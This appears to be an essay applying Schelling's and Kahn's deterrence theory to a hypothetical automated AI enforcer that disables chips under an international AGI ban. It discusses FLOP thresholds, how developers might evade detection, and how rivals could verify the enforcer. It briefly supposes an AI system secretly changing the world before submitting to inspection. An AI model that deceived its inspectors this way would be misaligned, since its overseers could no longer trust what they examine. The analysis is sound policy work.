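Binding oneself is risky because a threat that fails leaves its maker worse off than it needed to be. In the original game, if the developer violates the limit anyway, a council with an AI enforcer loses 15, whereas a council that had kept its freedom to choose would lose 10. Let *p* be the chance that the developer goes ahead despite the enforcer, perhaps because it wants AGI more than anyone realised or doubts that the enforcer works. The council then loses 15 × *p* on average with the enforcer and 10 without it, so it should install the enforcer if *p* is below 2/3. This threshold is high because acting on a violation is only slightly worse for the council than doing nothing.

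Schelling points out that some threats work only when a promise goes with them. A government can't persuade spies to come forward just by threatening to pursue them relentlessly. It also has to offer immunity to those who do. An automatic rule can provide both the threat and the promise, as long as it reliably leaves compliant states alone.

The other side must also learn of a commitment before it is too late to back down. In 1957, striking railway workers in Japan sat down on the tracks at more than 300 stations and halted nearly 200 trains. Schelling suggests that a driver might have beaten them by setting the train moving slowly, climbing down in plain view, and walking through the station to meet it on the other side. The strikers would then be the only people able to prevent a disaster. They could defeat this plan by locking themselves to the tracks and throwing away the key, but only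 if they convinced the driver of this before he left his cab. If they told him too late, nobody could stop the train. Similarly, an AI enforcer cannot deter a developer who learns of it only after starting a project that the developer cannot or will not stop.

### Schelling's ways of binding oneself

Schelling describes two ways to make a doubtful threat believable. A government can put itself in a position where it cannot avoid responding, or arrange to suffer an overwhelming loss if it doesn't respond.

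Burning bridges is the traditional example of removing the choice. An enemy may keep advancing if he expects the defenders to retreat over the bridge behind them. Once they have burned it, they can only fight, and he has to take that into account. The Greek commander Xenophon, facing an attack, placed his soldiers with their backs to an impassable ravine. In the 1950s Chiang Kai-shek, the Nationalist Chinese leader, moved many of his best troops to Quemoy, an island just off the Communist-held mainland. Evacuating them under fire would have been so difficult that they had to fight if attacked, and the United States probably had to help them.

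A tripwire leaves the choice in place but makes inaction more painful. Schelling asks what 7,000 American troops, or 12,000 Allied troops, could do against the Soviet army around Berlin, and answers, "Bluntly, they can die." Their deaths would make it almost impossible for the United States to let the matter rest. In the game, a tripwire increases the council's loss from holding back. An increase of just over 5 is enough, because the loss would then exceed 15 and the council would prefer to act. A smaller increase would not change its decision. Schelling argues that for commitments in general, the penalty for breaking one has to outweigh the temptation to break it, a condition that Anthropic's promise to pause did not meet.

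Tripwires work badly when the commitment has loopholes. The western sector of Berlin had clear borders and Western soldiers inside them, and the Soviet Union never dared to enter it. The Western commitment to the integrity of the whole city was vaguer, which let Western governments interpret it as not requiring force when the Berlin Wall went up. Schelling thinks the Soviets probably expected this. He suggests that when deterrence fails, it is usually because someone saw an option that the American government had failed to close off. Hendrycks and Khoja take the opposite view, that deterrence can work without precise lines.

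A government can also delegate the decision to someone with different incentives. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) says that an insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than a private motorist because it has to protect its reputation for later cases. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, he adds the examples of an extortionist who employs sadists and a proposal to give nuclear weapons to European governments, which might be more resolute than the United States in some crises. The council in the game could hand enforcement to an agency that can act without harm to itself but would lose its funding if it let a violation pass.

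Norway and Switzerland delegated the decision to resist an invasion to their own soldiers. A Norwegian directive of 1949 told officers to mobilise after an armed attack whether or not the government gave the order, to assume that any order to stop was false, and to keep resisting even if the enemy threatened to bomb the country in retaliation. In April 1940 the Swiss army similarly told every soldier to treat any sign that Switzerland would not fight as enemy propaganda. Schelling thinks the purpose was mainly internal discipline and morale, but suggests that such orders could also make resistance more credible. They come close to irrevocable automatic enforcement carried out by people, since an aggressor gains little by frightening a prime minister whom nobody will obey. But soldiers can still lose heart or decide that a particular order to surrender is genuine.

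Delegation has a weakness that Schelling illustrates with the sale of a house. The seller knows that a buyer would pay up to $20,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more. Buying the house for $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, more than he values it, so his refusal to go above $16,000 is sincere. The seller's best reply is to find the third party and offer a small sum to cancel the bet. If the third party refuses, the seller will sell for $16,000 and the third party will get nothing. Schelling concludes that commitments by contract usually just move the negotiation to different people. He suggests that the buyer could bet with many people at once, so that it would cost too much to bring them all into the negotiation.

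An AI enforcer can have the same weakness, because a violator may pressure whoever maintains its software or controls its override. Dividing that control among many governments that distrust each other serves the same purpose as betting with many people.

These methods share an idea that lawyers call the "last clear chance". Before an accident, there may be a period when only one party can still prevent it, and the law holds that party responsible. Strategists can exploit this by leaving the other side with the last chance to avoid a clash. A driver who visibly speeds up until he cannot stop in time forces the other driver to give way. Some American trucks in the 1950s carried notices that the driver had no control over the alarm or lock, so a robber could see that threatening him was useless.

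In Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, a chemist who supplies anarchists with explosives walks safely past the London police because he carries nitroglycerin in his jacket and keeps his hand on a rubber ball that would set it off. He explains that the explosive protects him only because the police believe he would use it, which is still his choice. Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* suggests that someone whose explosives would obviously go off in any assault may deter attackers much better than someone who controls the trigger. The police would then not have to judge whether the carrier was willing to set them off. An AI enforcer is supposed to make a council of governments' threats believable in the same way, by removing the council's choice about whether to carry them out.

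### What Schelling thought of automatic threats

Schelling accepted the logic of automatic retaliation but doubted that governments could make it convincing. He writes in *The Art of Commitment* that if the United States could credibly arrange to have no choice about destroying the world in response to Soviet misbehaviour, it would not even be crazy to do so, provided the Soviets were certain to understand the consequences and control themselves. Being bound to carry out the threat would then make carrying it out unnecessary. But he adds that it would be hard to stop the Soviets from expecting what his children called "one more chance". Merely announcing that a response is automatic does nothing to prevent that expectation.

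Leaders have made such announcements anyway. In 1959 the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, told the American statesman Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks to defend its position in Berlin, Soviet rockets would "fly automatically", and his colleagues repeated "automatically" in chorus. The French general Pierre Gallois thought this was shrewd. Schelling granted that it might have intimidated somebody, but he thought a country that spent $50 billion a year on defence should have something better than a ritual. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, President John F. Kennedy declared that any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against any country in the Western Hemisphere would require a full retaliatory response against the Soviet Union. Less than six months earlier, his defence secretary had set out a policy of controlled and flexible responses. Schelling found the declaration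 hard to reconcile with that policy, though not entirely incredible, and thought it must have made all-out war after a single nuclear explosion somewhat more likely.

A French nuclear strike would hurt the Soviet Union badly but bring about France's own destruction, so some French commentators wanted more than declarations. They proposed a legal arrangement that would put the nuclear force beyond civilian control. Schelling mentions this in a footnote and then turns to a much more modest device. He says tanks are of little use against rioters because everyone knows the crews are unlikely to shoot, so the army protects the tanks with bumpers that give a mild electric shock. The bumper is more credible than the gun both because it is automatic and because it threatens much less harm.

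This example is probably a better model for an AI enforcer that disables chips than anything in nuclear strategy. If the automatic response is as mild as an electric bumper, acting may lower the council's payoff in the game by only 5, and the council might be willing to act without a machine. The case for automation is therefore strongest when the response would hurt the enforcing states, which is also when a mistake would hurt them most.

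### Kahn's three machines

In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), Herman Kahn, who worked at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, imagined automatic retaliation with no limit on the damage. *Air Force Magazine* reprinted parts of the book as *Herman Kahn’s Doomsday Machine* (2014).

Kahn supposes that the United States could spend about $10 billion on a Doomsday Machine, a device whose only function is to destroy all human life. Engineers bury it, perhaps thousands of feet down, and connect it to a computer that receives signals from hundreds of sensors around the country. If, say, five nuclear bombs explode over the United States, the computer sets off the device. Its purpose is what Kahn calls Type I deterrence, the prevention of a direct attack on the United States. A Soviet leader who ordered such an attack would be killing himself and his whole population, because the device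 would go off without any further decision by an American.

The Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine extends this threat to lesser offences. Kahn's Type II deterrence concerns severe aggression against countries other than the United States, and Type III concerns minor provocations. To deter both, the computer needs to be well informed about world affairs. The United States publishes a detailed criminal code of everything the Soviet Union may not do, and announces that the computer will blow up the world if it detects any violation.

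Apart from its absurd penalty, this machine is the closest of the three to an AI enforcer, because it has to interpret a state's conduct and compare it with a written rule. The original Doomsday Machine only has to count explosions. Kahn's remarks on arms control suggest how hard it would be to write the rule. *Herman Kahn* (Wohlstetter, 2010), a collection of highlights from Kahn's books, includes his warning that the people who draft a treaty must guard against every form of cheating years in advance, while the cheat knows everything they knew and has the benefit of later research. Kahn also expected rival codes to cause trouble, since the Soviets would rush to publish their own.

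Under the Homicide Pact Machine, a failure of Type I deterrence automatically leads the two sides to destroy each other. Kahn thinks it has many of the same drawbacks as the Doomsday Machine, in a less extreme form. With some irony, he says its main advantage is that policymakers would rather be killed by the other side's equipment than by their own. He considers the idea especially dangerous because some people no longer find it bizarre.

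### Why Kahn rejected them

Kahn described the Doomsday Machine to discredit a way of thinking about nuclear war. The machine, which the film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) parodied, is so well known that readers sometimes take him for its advocate. According to the magazine's introduction, the orthodox view by 1960 was that any nuclear war would be instant, automatic and total. Kahn thought this foolish and wanted options between surrender and the end of the world. A machine that made the orthodox view literally true would show people what was wrong with it. He had worried that some colonel might draw up an official requirement for the device, but to his surprise, everyone thought it unacceptable.

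Wohlstetter lists six qualities that Kahn wanted in a deterrent. It should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable.

The Doomsday Machine is about as frightening as anything could be. It is also inexorable, meaning that nothing can stop the response once an attack has occurred. Kahn doubted that human leaders would be inexorable, even after a nuclear attack on their own country. A president whose anger subsided for long enough would realise that he could not undo the damage, and that making the best of a bad situation might make more sense than revenge. This view is harsher than Arms Control Wonk's, since it suggests that even the most natural threat of retaliation may have an *r* below one. The machine is persuasive because its response does not depend on anyone's nerve, which an enemy could doubt. It is also fairly cheap, at a fifth of Schelling's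 figure for the country's annual defence spending.

Kahn is more guarded about accidents. He calls the machine the "ideal" deterrent against direct attack only after setting aside coding errors, which he describes as an important technical consideration. He also reports asking people to choose between an invulnerable defence system with a 1% risk of starting an accidental war and one that was safe from accidents but open to a clever attack. Most preferred the second.

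The machine fails on control. Kahn concedes that it maximises the probability that deterrence will work, but objects that if deterrence failed, it would kill too many people, and do so "too automatically", with no opportunity for anyone to intervene or make a final decision. In the game, the council should bind itself when its loss from acting, multiplied by the chance of failure, is less than 10. If the loss is 15, it can accept any chance of failure below 2/3. If acting means the end of humanity and the council counts that as a loss of 100,000, the chance of failure has to be below 0.01%.

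Kahn also objected to replacing the computer with a human decision. He thought that neither the United States nor its allies would spend billions of dollars to give a few individuals the power of life and death over the whole world. The same problem can arise if a small group is given an override so that an AI enforcer isn't irrevocable. If the enforcer is powerful enough, whoever controls it becomes a danger too.

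Kahn also thought many people would regard building the machine as the most provocative thing a country could do short of attacking, and some would find it worse than an attack. Decision-makers would find a weapon aimed at their own population repugnant. Most of them, he thought, would rather make concessions to the point of surrender, or live with a large risk of surprise attack, than build one. The superpowers would not build one mainly because both were fairly satisfied with the status quo. The United States already had so much, and the Soviet Union expected to gain more without excessive risk. Wohlstetter quotes Kahn on the broader policy of threatening general war over minor provocations. If such a threat is credible, it is too dangerous to live with, and if it isn't, allies will find the protection unreliable.

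How much of this applies to AI enforcement depends largely on the size of the response. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling wrote that no threat is too large for deterrence alone unless its size makes people doubt it, because a threat that succeeds is never carried out. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, he allows for the possibility that a threat will fail, and so favours the smallest threat that still deters. Kahn's machine combines certainty with unlimited destruction, but a certain response can deter while being much milder than a doubtful one, so much of that destruction is unnecessary.

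Kahn might not have accepted this reasoning. He suggested that a small but certain punishment may be the better deterrent for a criminal, but that nations may respond more to a small risk of utter destruction than to the certainty of lesser damage. If he was right, leaders give more weight to how bad the worst outcome is than to how likely it is, and raising *r* to one would achieve less than the formula implies. This was his judgement about how states behave, and it seems more plausible for invasions than for training runs. A government that knows an enforcer will reliably disable its chips has little to gain from paying for the project, whatever its attitude to risk.

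### A step that no state has taken

In *Leaders without Reason and Machines without Souls* (2025), Reiter considers whether a leader could tie his own hands by letting a computer go to war without a human decision. This is more extreme than anything on Schelling's list except the explosives that go off by themselves. A garrison's government can still accept the humiliation, and a human delegate can disobey, but the computer leaves nobody to make the choice. Reiter concludes that states are deeply averse to this step and that none has taken it, not even the Soviet Union with its Perimeter system, which others have cited as an example.

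Reiter also examines an easier way of seeming to have no choice: appearing mad enough to accept any loss. He finds that truly mad leaders do not come to power, and that sane leaders who pretend to be mad do not convince anyone. These findings support Schelling's low opinion of Khrushchev's chorus and leave fewer alternatives to a real device.

Reiter describes an aversion to machines that could start a war. States might feel differently about a machine that could only shut down chips, particularly if a mistake meant losing a few weeks of computing time. But any state thinking of breaking the ban will also know the record. If governments have always kept the final decision for themselves, even when their survival seemed to depend on deterrence, that state has some reason to suspect that a supposedly unstoppable enforcer has an off switch.

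## What an AI enforcer would threaten and whom it could deter

Kahn's Doomsday Machine and an AI enforcer would both respond to a violation without waiting for anyone to decide. Kahn's machine deters purely by punishment, since it kills everyone without undoing the attack. An AI enforcer would deter mostly by denial, because it would disable one project and leave the violator's cities, army and economy alone.

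A violator would also have different reasons to doubt nuclear and conventional threats. Wirtz (2018), in *How Does Nuclear Deterrence Differ from Conventional Deterrence?*, calls conventional military threats "contestable" because the target can fight back and may prevent the threatener from carrying them out. Large nuclear threats are barely contestable, since no existing defence can stop more than a few warheads. People therefore doubt nuclear threats mainly because the threatener may be unwilling to act, and conventional threats largely because it may be unable to.

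Automating a threat removes the threatener's choice about whether to carry it out, so it helps only with doubts about willingness, not ability. But a developer can resist a threat to disable its chips by burying them, spreading them over many sites, or attacking the enforcer.

### The chance of success

Let *s* be the probability that enforcement, once it begins, prevents a project from producing AGI instead of just delaying it. Cheating is then a bad bet when

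*d* × *r* × *s* > *G* / (*G* + *L*),

assuming that a failed attempt at enforcement costs the violator nothing. With a prize of 10, a loss of 20 and 80% detection, an enforcer that is certain to respond must succeed more than 42% of the time. An enforcer that always responds but succeeds only 30% of the time gives a total of 0.24, which is too low to deter. A council that acts on just half of the violations it detects but succeeds 90% of the time gives 0.36, which is enough.

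A council might have a higher *s* than a machine because it can improvise when its first attempt fails, although a preset response can also include further steps. If three independent attempts each had a 40% chance of success, at least one would succeed 78% of the time. The chance would be lower for real attempts because they wouldn't be independent. A bunker that withstands one cyberattack will probably withstand the next.

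Denial on its own also keeps *L* small. If the violator loses only its chips and the money it has spent, *L* might be 2 instead of 20. Then *G* / (*G* + *L*) is 0.83, and even a certain response cannot deter the violator when monitors miss a fifth of violations. Adding sanctions that cost the violator another 18 lowers the figure to 0.33. *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity*, a review in per Concordiam of a book on deterrence by denial, reports a similar point from the book's editors, that a highly motivated challenger may attack even when failure is likely, so strategists often add a punishment. An AI enforcer meant to deter projects, and not only to stop them, might need to trigger sanctions as well as disable chips.

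### Why denial is easier to believe

Most classic studies consider denial more reliable than punishment, according to Mazarr's *Understanding Deterrence* (2018). An attacker can see the forces in its path, but it can persuade itself that the defender will be unwilling to punish it. *Beyond deterrence* adds that a defender can demonstrate its capacity for denial through exercises, but has more trouble showing that it will be willing to punish afterwards.

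The game between the developer and the council shows another advantage. The council loses 10 if a violation stands. Let *c* be the cost of acting, including any retaliation. If the council acts, it pays *c* and still loses the 10 whenever enforcement fails, so its average loss is

*c* + 10 × (1 − *s*).

This is less than 10 whenever *c* is less than 10 × *s*, and the council will then act without a machine. A punishment that leaves the project running has an *s* of zero, so a council that considers only the case in front of it will never carry one out, however cheap it is. (A council that worries about its reputation might.)

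| Response | Cost of acting *c* | Chance of success *s* | Council's loss if it acts | Would it act unaided? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disabling chips in a weak state | 1 | 0.9 | 2 | Yes |
| Sabotage that usually causes only a delay | 4 | 0.3 | 11 | No |
| Sanctions that leave the project running | 3 | 0 | 13 | No |
| Disabling chips in a nuclear-armed state | 12 | 0.9 | 13 | No |

The case for automation therefore weakens as enforcement becomes more precise and less harmful to the council. If the council loses 1 by disabling a weak state's chips and the operation works 90% of the time, the violator has little reason to expect the council to hesitate, and a machine adds little beyond speed. The case is much stronger against a nuclear-armed violator. The council might lose 12 from the same operation because the violator could retaliate, so a council with a free choice would do nothing.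 Here automation could raise *r* from zero to one.

An autonomous enforcer also shifts the credibility problem to the violator, whose threat to retaliate becomes hard to believe. Such a threat works by frightening whoever has to decide on enforcement, so it no longer serves that purpose once the enforcer has disabled the chips. Retaliating at that point would risk a nuclear war without reviving the project.

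That is some comfort to the enforcing states, but they would still suffer if the violator retaliated, which it might do out of anger or to discourage further interference. Delaney notes that AI infrastructure is closely tied to economic and military power, so its owner may see an attack on it as more escalatory than the attacker intended.

States have usually avoided this kind of bargain, even with close allies. Mazarr recounts that during the drafting of the NATO treaty, the European allies wanted a commitment as close to automatic as possible, but the US Congress wanted to preserve its war powers. Under the compromise, each member takes "such action as it deems necessary" if another is attacked.

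Developers could also make denial less precise. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects become very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, the only threat left will be missile strikes, a situation they consider dangerously unstable. Better defences would lower *s* for the mild responses and leave only those with a high *c*. An AI enforcer that had to rely on missiles would be more like Kahn's machine than one that could switch off chips would be.

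### A rule that a machine could apply

An automatic enforcer needs a rule stated in advance, a trigger its sensors can detect, and a response it can carry out. The most detailed candidate for a rule is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Although the treaty is about superintelligence, it is meant to halt progress earlier, before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research.

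The draft measures training in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations that a computer performs. It sets these limits:

| Activity | Treatment under the draft |
| --- | --- |
| Training below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors and may use only listed techniques |
| Further training of models that predate the treaty, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |
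| Any training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Chip clusters with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s | Must be in declared, monitored facilities |

The upper limit is below what some existing models needed, including DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and are roughly what a well-funded university laboratory has, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft.

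The limits on training and on chips reinforce each other. Scher and colleagues calculate that a small unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s would take about a week to reach the lower training limit of 10²² FLOP and two years to reach the upper limit of 10²⁴.

Anyone who trains above the limits without authorisation is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. This presumption would let an automatic enforcer count operations without having to judge anyone's intentions. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* argues for a similar approach, noting that nuclear agreements use measurable quantities, such as 8 kg of plutonium, and don't try to ban "whatever weapons might end humanity". It favours limits on dangerous capabilities, such as autonomous replication, and regards limits on computation as a blunt substitute. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit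 capabilities, but say that nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it. An enforcer that has to act during training therefore seems to need limits on computation.

People would enforce the draft treaty. A state that suspects a violation notifies the accused state, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Executive Council, which initially consists of the United States and China, can then order an inspection, and the accused state must admit the inspectors within 24 hours. If the council finds a violation, it can demand closer monitoring or the surrender of chips, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions. These include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and, as a last resort, military strikes.

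The council needs consensus for all of this, so either superpower can block a finding against itself. A state with credible evidence may take Protective Actions without the council's approval, and the council reviews them afterwards. A violator could therefore still be punished despite its veto, but no state is obliged to act. If the United States broke the rules, China would have to decide by itself whether to attack the data centres of a nuclear power, and political enforcement is least believable in that situation. Scher and colleagues also ask parties not to treat a measured Protective Action as a provocation or retaliate for it. If states kept this promise, *c* would be much lower, but a state that has just broken the treaty may break this promise too.

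Under the draft, a declared training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP cannot begin until both countries' inspectors approve it in writing, so a deadlock keeps the chips idle without anyone having to decide on a punishment. An AI enforcer could extend this principle by cutting off any declared chips whose operation count passed the limit. That would require secure controls built into the chips. Based on an earlier estimate, Scher and colleagues think these controls would take another two to five years to develop.

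Hidden chips are a harder problem. Their owner would presumably have removed any such controls, and the evidence would often come from whistleblowers, interviews or satellite images, which are difficult to turn into a trigger. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to find clusters of 100,000 chips easily and probably those of 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and think that finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. At the speed they assume for 16 chips, 100 would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about four months and 1,000 in about 12 days. The accused state's five days to explain itself would use up nearly half of those 12 days. (Crossing the line is still a long way from building AGI. A run a hundred times larger would take those 1,000 chips more than three years.)

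Automated enforcement would thus be easiest to build for declared sites, where a council could also act with little difficulty. It would be hardest to build for secret sites in a nuclear-armed state, where a council would be most reluctant to act.

### Which developers would respond

A government that expects AGI to kill its own citizens doesn't need an enforcer to restrain it, much as Katzke and Futerman argued. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025), adds that such a government would want to help enforce a ban on others. For that government, the enforcer's main benefit is restraining other states, and its main drawback is that it might mistakenly attack a data centre that complies with the limits.

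The same source describes a more reckless leader, who thinks AGI has a 95% chance of bringing wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. This leader will want to build it unless extinction seems more than 19 times as bad as success seems good. Yudkowsky and Soares propose that a coalition of great powers make clear that it would act in self-defence against any attempt to build AGI. This depends on the leader believing the threat, so automation could most plausibly deter a reckless leader of a state with moderate ambitions and much to lose.

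Denial should also deter firms well, and better than fines do. Suppose a firm expects a profit of 10 from a forbidden model, and regulators catch 80% of violators and fine them 5. If the firm can keep its model after paying the fine, it still makes 6 on average and will go ahead. Now suppose an enforcer instead destroys the model in 80% of cases, after the firm has spent 3 on it. The firm loses 0.4 on average and has no reason to start. The lawyer's essay warns that an AGI ban modelled on the European Union's AI Act would rely mainly on fines, which companies could treat as a cost of doing business.

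A state that thinks a rival is about to overtake it is much harder to deter. Mazarr finds that aggressors act out of a desperate sense of necessity as often as out of opportunism, and then talk themselves into believing they can win. His example is Japan, which convinced itself in 1941 that it could win a war against the United States. If complying while the rival builds AGI would leave such a state 50 worse off, its prize for cheating rises from 10 to 60. If a successful response would inflict a loss of 20 and the chance of detection is 80%, even an enforcer that is certain to respond must succeed more than 94% of the time to deter it.

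A better remedy is to convince this state that the same enforcer will stop its rival. Mazarr says that successful dissuasion almost always includes some reassurance, and an enforcer that treats everyone alike could provide that reassurance. If the rival controlled the enforcer, the state would become more desperate.

A group that expects its AGI to defeat the enforcer may not care how certain the response is. Wirtz notes that conventional deterrence lasts only until the target thinks it has found a way around it with tolerable losses. Hitler attacked France once he believed that blitzkrieg, a fast armoured offensive, would make French and British resistance collapse. An AGI project is unusual because the AGI it builds might itself provide the way around the threat.

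Deterrence depends on the group's own estimate of *s*, which may be far too low. If the group thinks the enforcer has only a 10% chance of success, then with 80% detection and a certain response, *L* has to be above 115 to outweigh a prize of 10. Harsher penalties do little good because the group expects to escape them. Even if deterrence fails, the enforcer may still be able to stop the group, particularly if it acts before the AGI exists, which is a good reason to set the trigger early. MIRI recommends drawing red lines around the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, long before a model becomes dangerous.

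Finally, no threat can deter people who don't know they are breaking a limit. MIRI points out that developers cannot reliably predict a model's abilities, and that later improvements can add new ones. A careful laboratory could therefore exceed a limit on capabilities without knowing it. A limit on computation is easier to check in advance, and Scher and colleagues chose 10²² FLOP partly so that hobbyists wouldn't exceed it by accident. Still, an engineer might miscalculate the computation a run needs, or start a larger run than the firm had approved.

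The lawyer's essay favours strict liability, under which a violator is responsible regardless of intent or care. This would encourage developers to stay well within the limit. But if the enforcer began by destroying the hardware, an honest mistake would be very expensive. Pausing the run and demanding an explanation would do little harm to an innocent developer. A guilty one would gain nothing from the delay as long as the chips stayed off.

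### Staying just under the line

Developers can work out from a clear rule exactly how much they can get away with. The lawyer compares this to multinational companies that avoid tax without quite breaking the law, and thinks they achieve perhaps 80% of what the law was supposed to prevent. If a ban only limited computation, company lawyers would look for gaps in it in the same way.

Scher and colleagues anticipate some of these tactics. Their draft forbids owners to avoid monitoring by splitting up a large cluster or moving chips between sites, and it forbids networking small clusters into a large one. It also restricts research into more efficient training methods and into training spread across many locations. A developer who stops just short of the prohibited 10²⁴ FLOP is still in the monitored band, where inspectors check its code and data. To escape them, it has to stay below 10²² FLOP,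 a hundredth of the prohibited amount. Some of these provisions suit a machine better than others, because counting operations is simple, but deciding whether a company moved its chips to evade inspection or to save on electricity requires judgement.

A mild response makes it practical to set a low threshold for enforcement. This helps against salami tactics, where a developer exceeds the limit in small steps. Nobody would believe that Kahn's doomsday machine would, or should, destroy the world over a training run 1% above the limit. Pausing that run would be proportionate, so an AI enforcer could credibly threaten to do it.

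A developer who stays below the limit has also been deterred from doing what the treaty forbids. Whether that is enough depends on whether models trained below the limit are safe, which may change as training methods improve.

### Stopping a project without deterring it

An enforcer that stopped every forbidden project would keep the ban intact even if it deterred nobody. This also distinguishes it from the Doomsday Machine, which is worthless once deterrence fails. *Beyond deterrence* argues more generally that the means of denial remain useful for actual defence. When a project's leaders are desperate, overconfident or unaware of the rule, the ability to stop the project may be most of the enforcer's value.

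Governments have often tried to stop weapons programmes that they had failed to deter. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and later cyberattacks on Iran's and North Korea's. Iran's case shows why delays should not count towards *s*. Stuxnet destroyed many Iranian centrifuges in 2010, yet in June 2025 Israel and the United States thought it necessary to bomb Iran's nuclear facilities.

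An enforcer that deters nobody has to stop every project that is attempted. If it stops 95% of projects and ten groups try independently, there is a 40% chance that at least one succeeds. If fear of the enforcer keeps nine of them from trying, the chance falls to 5%. Deterring a project also spares the enforcing states a confrontation and possible retaliation. Freedman's *Introduction—The Evolution of Deterrence Strategy and Research* describes deterrence as truly successful when a potential aggressor no longer seriously considers aggression.

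Deterring developers also requires more publicity than stopping their projects. A secret enforcer would deter nobody, but it could stop projects as well as a public one, and perhaps better, because developers would not know what to evade.

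## How rivals could know that the enforcer will act

In *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union switches on a doomsday machine a few days before its leader plans to announce it. Before the announcement, a rogue American general orders a bombing raid, and Washington learns of the machine only when the bombers are on their way. The machine works as designed, but it could not deter the raid because the Soviet Union had kept it secret.

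Leskelä's *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* (2020) mentions Soviet control systems that could apparently retaliate on sensor readings alone, and calls it inexplicable that the Soviet government told outsiders so little about them. Even if these systems were fully automatic, which Reiter disputes, they could not deter Americans who had never heard of them.

Deterrence depends on the violator's estimate of *r*, so a convincing fake enforcer would deter as well as a real one. A fake would also be cheaper and could never attack an innocent data centre by mistake, so a rival has good reason to suspect that the enforcer is fake.

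### What a rival has to believe

| The rival must believe that | Possible evidence | Why it may still be false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The system exists | Visits by inspectors, public demonstrations | The owner may have staged them |
| It is switched on | Regular drills | The owner may switch it on only for drills |
| It can succeed | Drills on declared chips | A real violator would hide and defend its chips |
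| It will follow its rule | Reading its code, staging violations | It may behave differently in a real case |
| Its owner cannot quietly disable it | Shared control, inspection of every access route | Inspectors may have missed a back door |
| Its successors will behave alike | Agreed procedures for replacing it | Nobody can test a system that does not exist yet |

Exercises can support the first three beliefs, as they do for armies. For example, an enforcer's owners could let it shut down a declared cluster in front of foreign inspectors. The other three beliefs are about what the machine and its owners will do later, which is much harder to demonstrate.

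Small doubts can combine to defeat deterrence. With a prize of 10, a loss of 20 and an 80% chance of detection, a potential violator is deterred only if it puts the chance of a successful response above 42%. If it is 90% confident in each of the six beliefs and treats them as independent, it estimates that chance at 53% and complies. If it is only 85% confident in each, its estimate falls to 38% and it cheats.

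### Leskelä's survey of commitment mechanisms

Leskelä asks how advanced AI systems could make credible commitments to one another. She mostly leaves aside commitments to humans, but states would probably use advanced AI to examine an enforcer. She finds potentially serious drawbacks in every mechanism she considers.

The crudest way to show rivals that the enforcer will act is to use an automatic device so simple that outsiders can see how it works. A chip that stops after a set number of operations would come close. Leskelä points out that whoever installs such a device is still an intelligent agent, who can arrange the surroundings so that it never triggers, for example by doing the forbidden work on other chips. The device can also trigger by mistake. Unusual weather has nearly set off nuclear launches this way. Designers who understand their rivals poorly will choose worse triggers.

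The survey also covers delegation, one of Schelling's methods. A manager whose only job is to keep a company in its market may fight off newcomers even when this reduces profits. An AI enforcer that pursued only the treaty's aims would be such a delegate. But outsiders have to believe that the delegate has those goals, and a complex AI may be no easier to understand than the government behind it. Leskelä suggests training the delegate for one specific situation and letting outsiders watch the training.

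AI systems might also let each other inspect their inner workings. Leskelä expects this to be difficult if they are trained with today's methods. Humans share an evolutionary history and adapted to live together, so they may be better at judging one another's honesty than independently trained AI systems would be. Later systems might redesign themselves to be easier to understand, because trust brings gains from trade. Even then, a system could secretly change something in the outside world before submitting to inspection, and the inspectors would find nothing wrong with the system itself.

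Rivals that cannot read each other could jointly build a far more capable system to read them all. No single party could easily bias it in secret, but it would be expensive and would have to keep growing as the systems it examined improved. Trust could also pass through intermediaries. If A trusts B because they share components, and B trusts C because they have a history together, A and C can verify their agreements through B. This works only where such links exist.

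A good record is weak evidence when the stakes rise, because most agents would behave honestly while the stakes are low, whatever they planned to do later. For example, shutting down twenty small firms would show little about how an enforcer would treat a nuclear power or its own builders.

Leskelä concludes that AI systems would find it easier to commit to cooperation than to threats. Proving an intention often requires the other side to help check it, and the target of a threat may refuse. Simple automatic devices are an exception because they need little explanation. An AI enforcer is a mixed case. Signatories have a reason to inspect it, since it protects them from one another, but a state that refused to sign the treaty might also refuse to inspect the enforcer.

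### Programs that read each other's code

Open-source game theory studies games in which players can read each other's decision procedures. Its standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) uses a version in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. A player gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and each gets 1.

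Now let each player submit a program that reads the other program's code before choosing. A program called CliqueBot cooperates if the other code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. If both players submit CliqueBot, both get 2. A player who switches to a program that always defects gets only 1, because the other player's CliqueBot defects too when the code doesn't match. Neither player can gain by switching, so cooperation is stable. Game theorists call this a program equilibrium.

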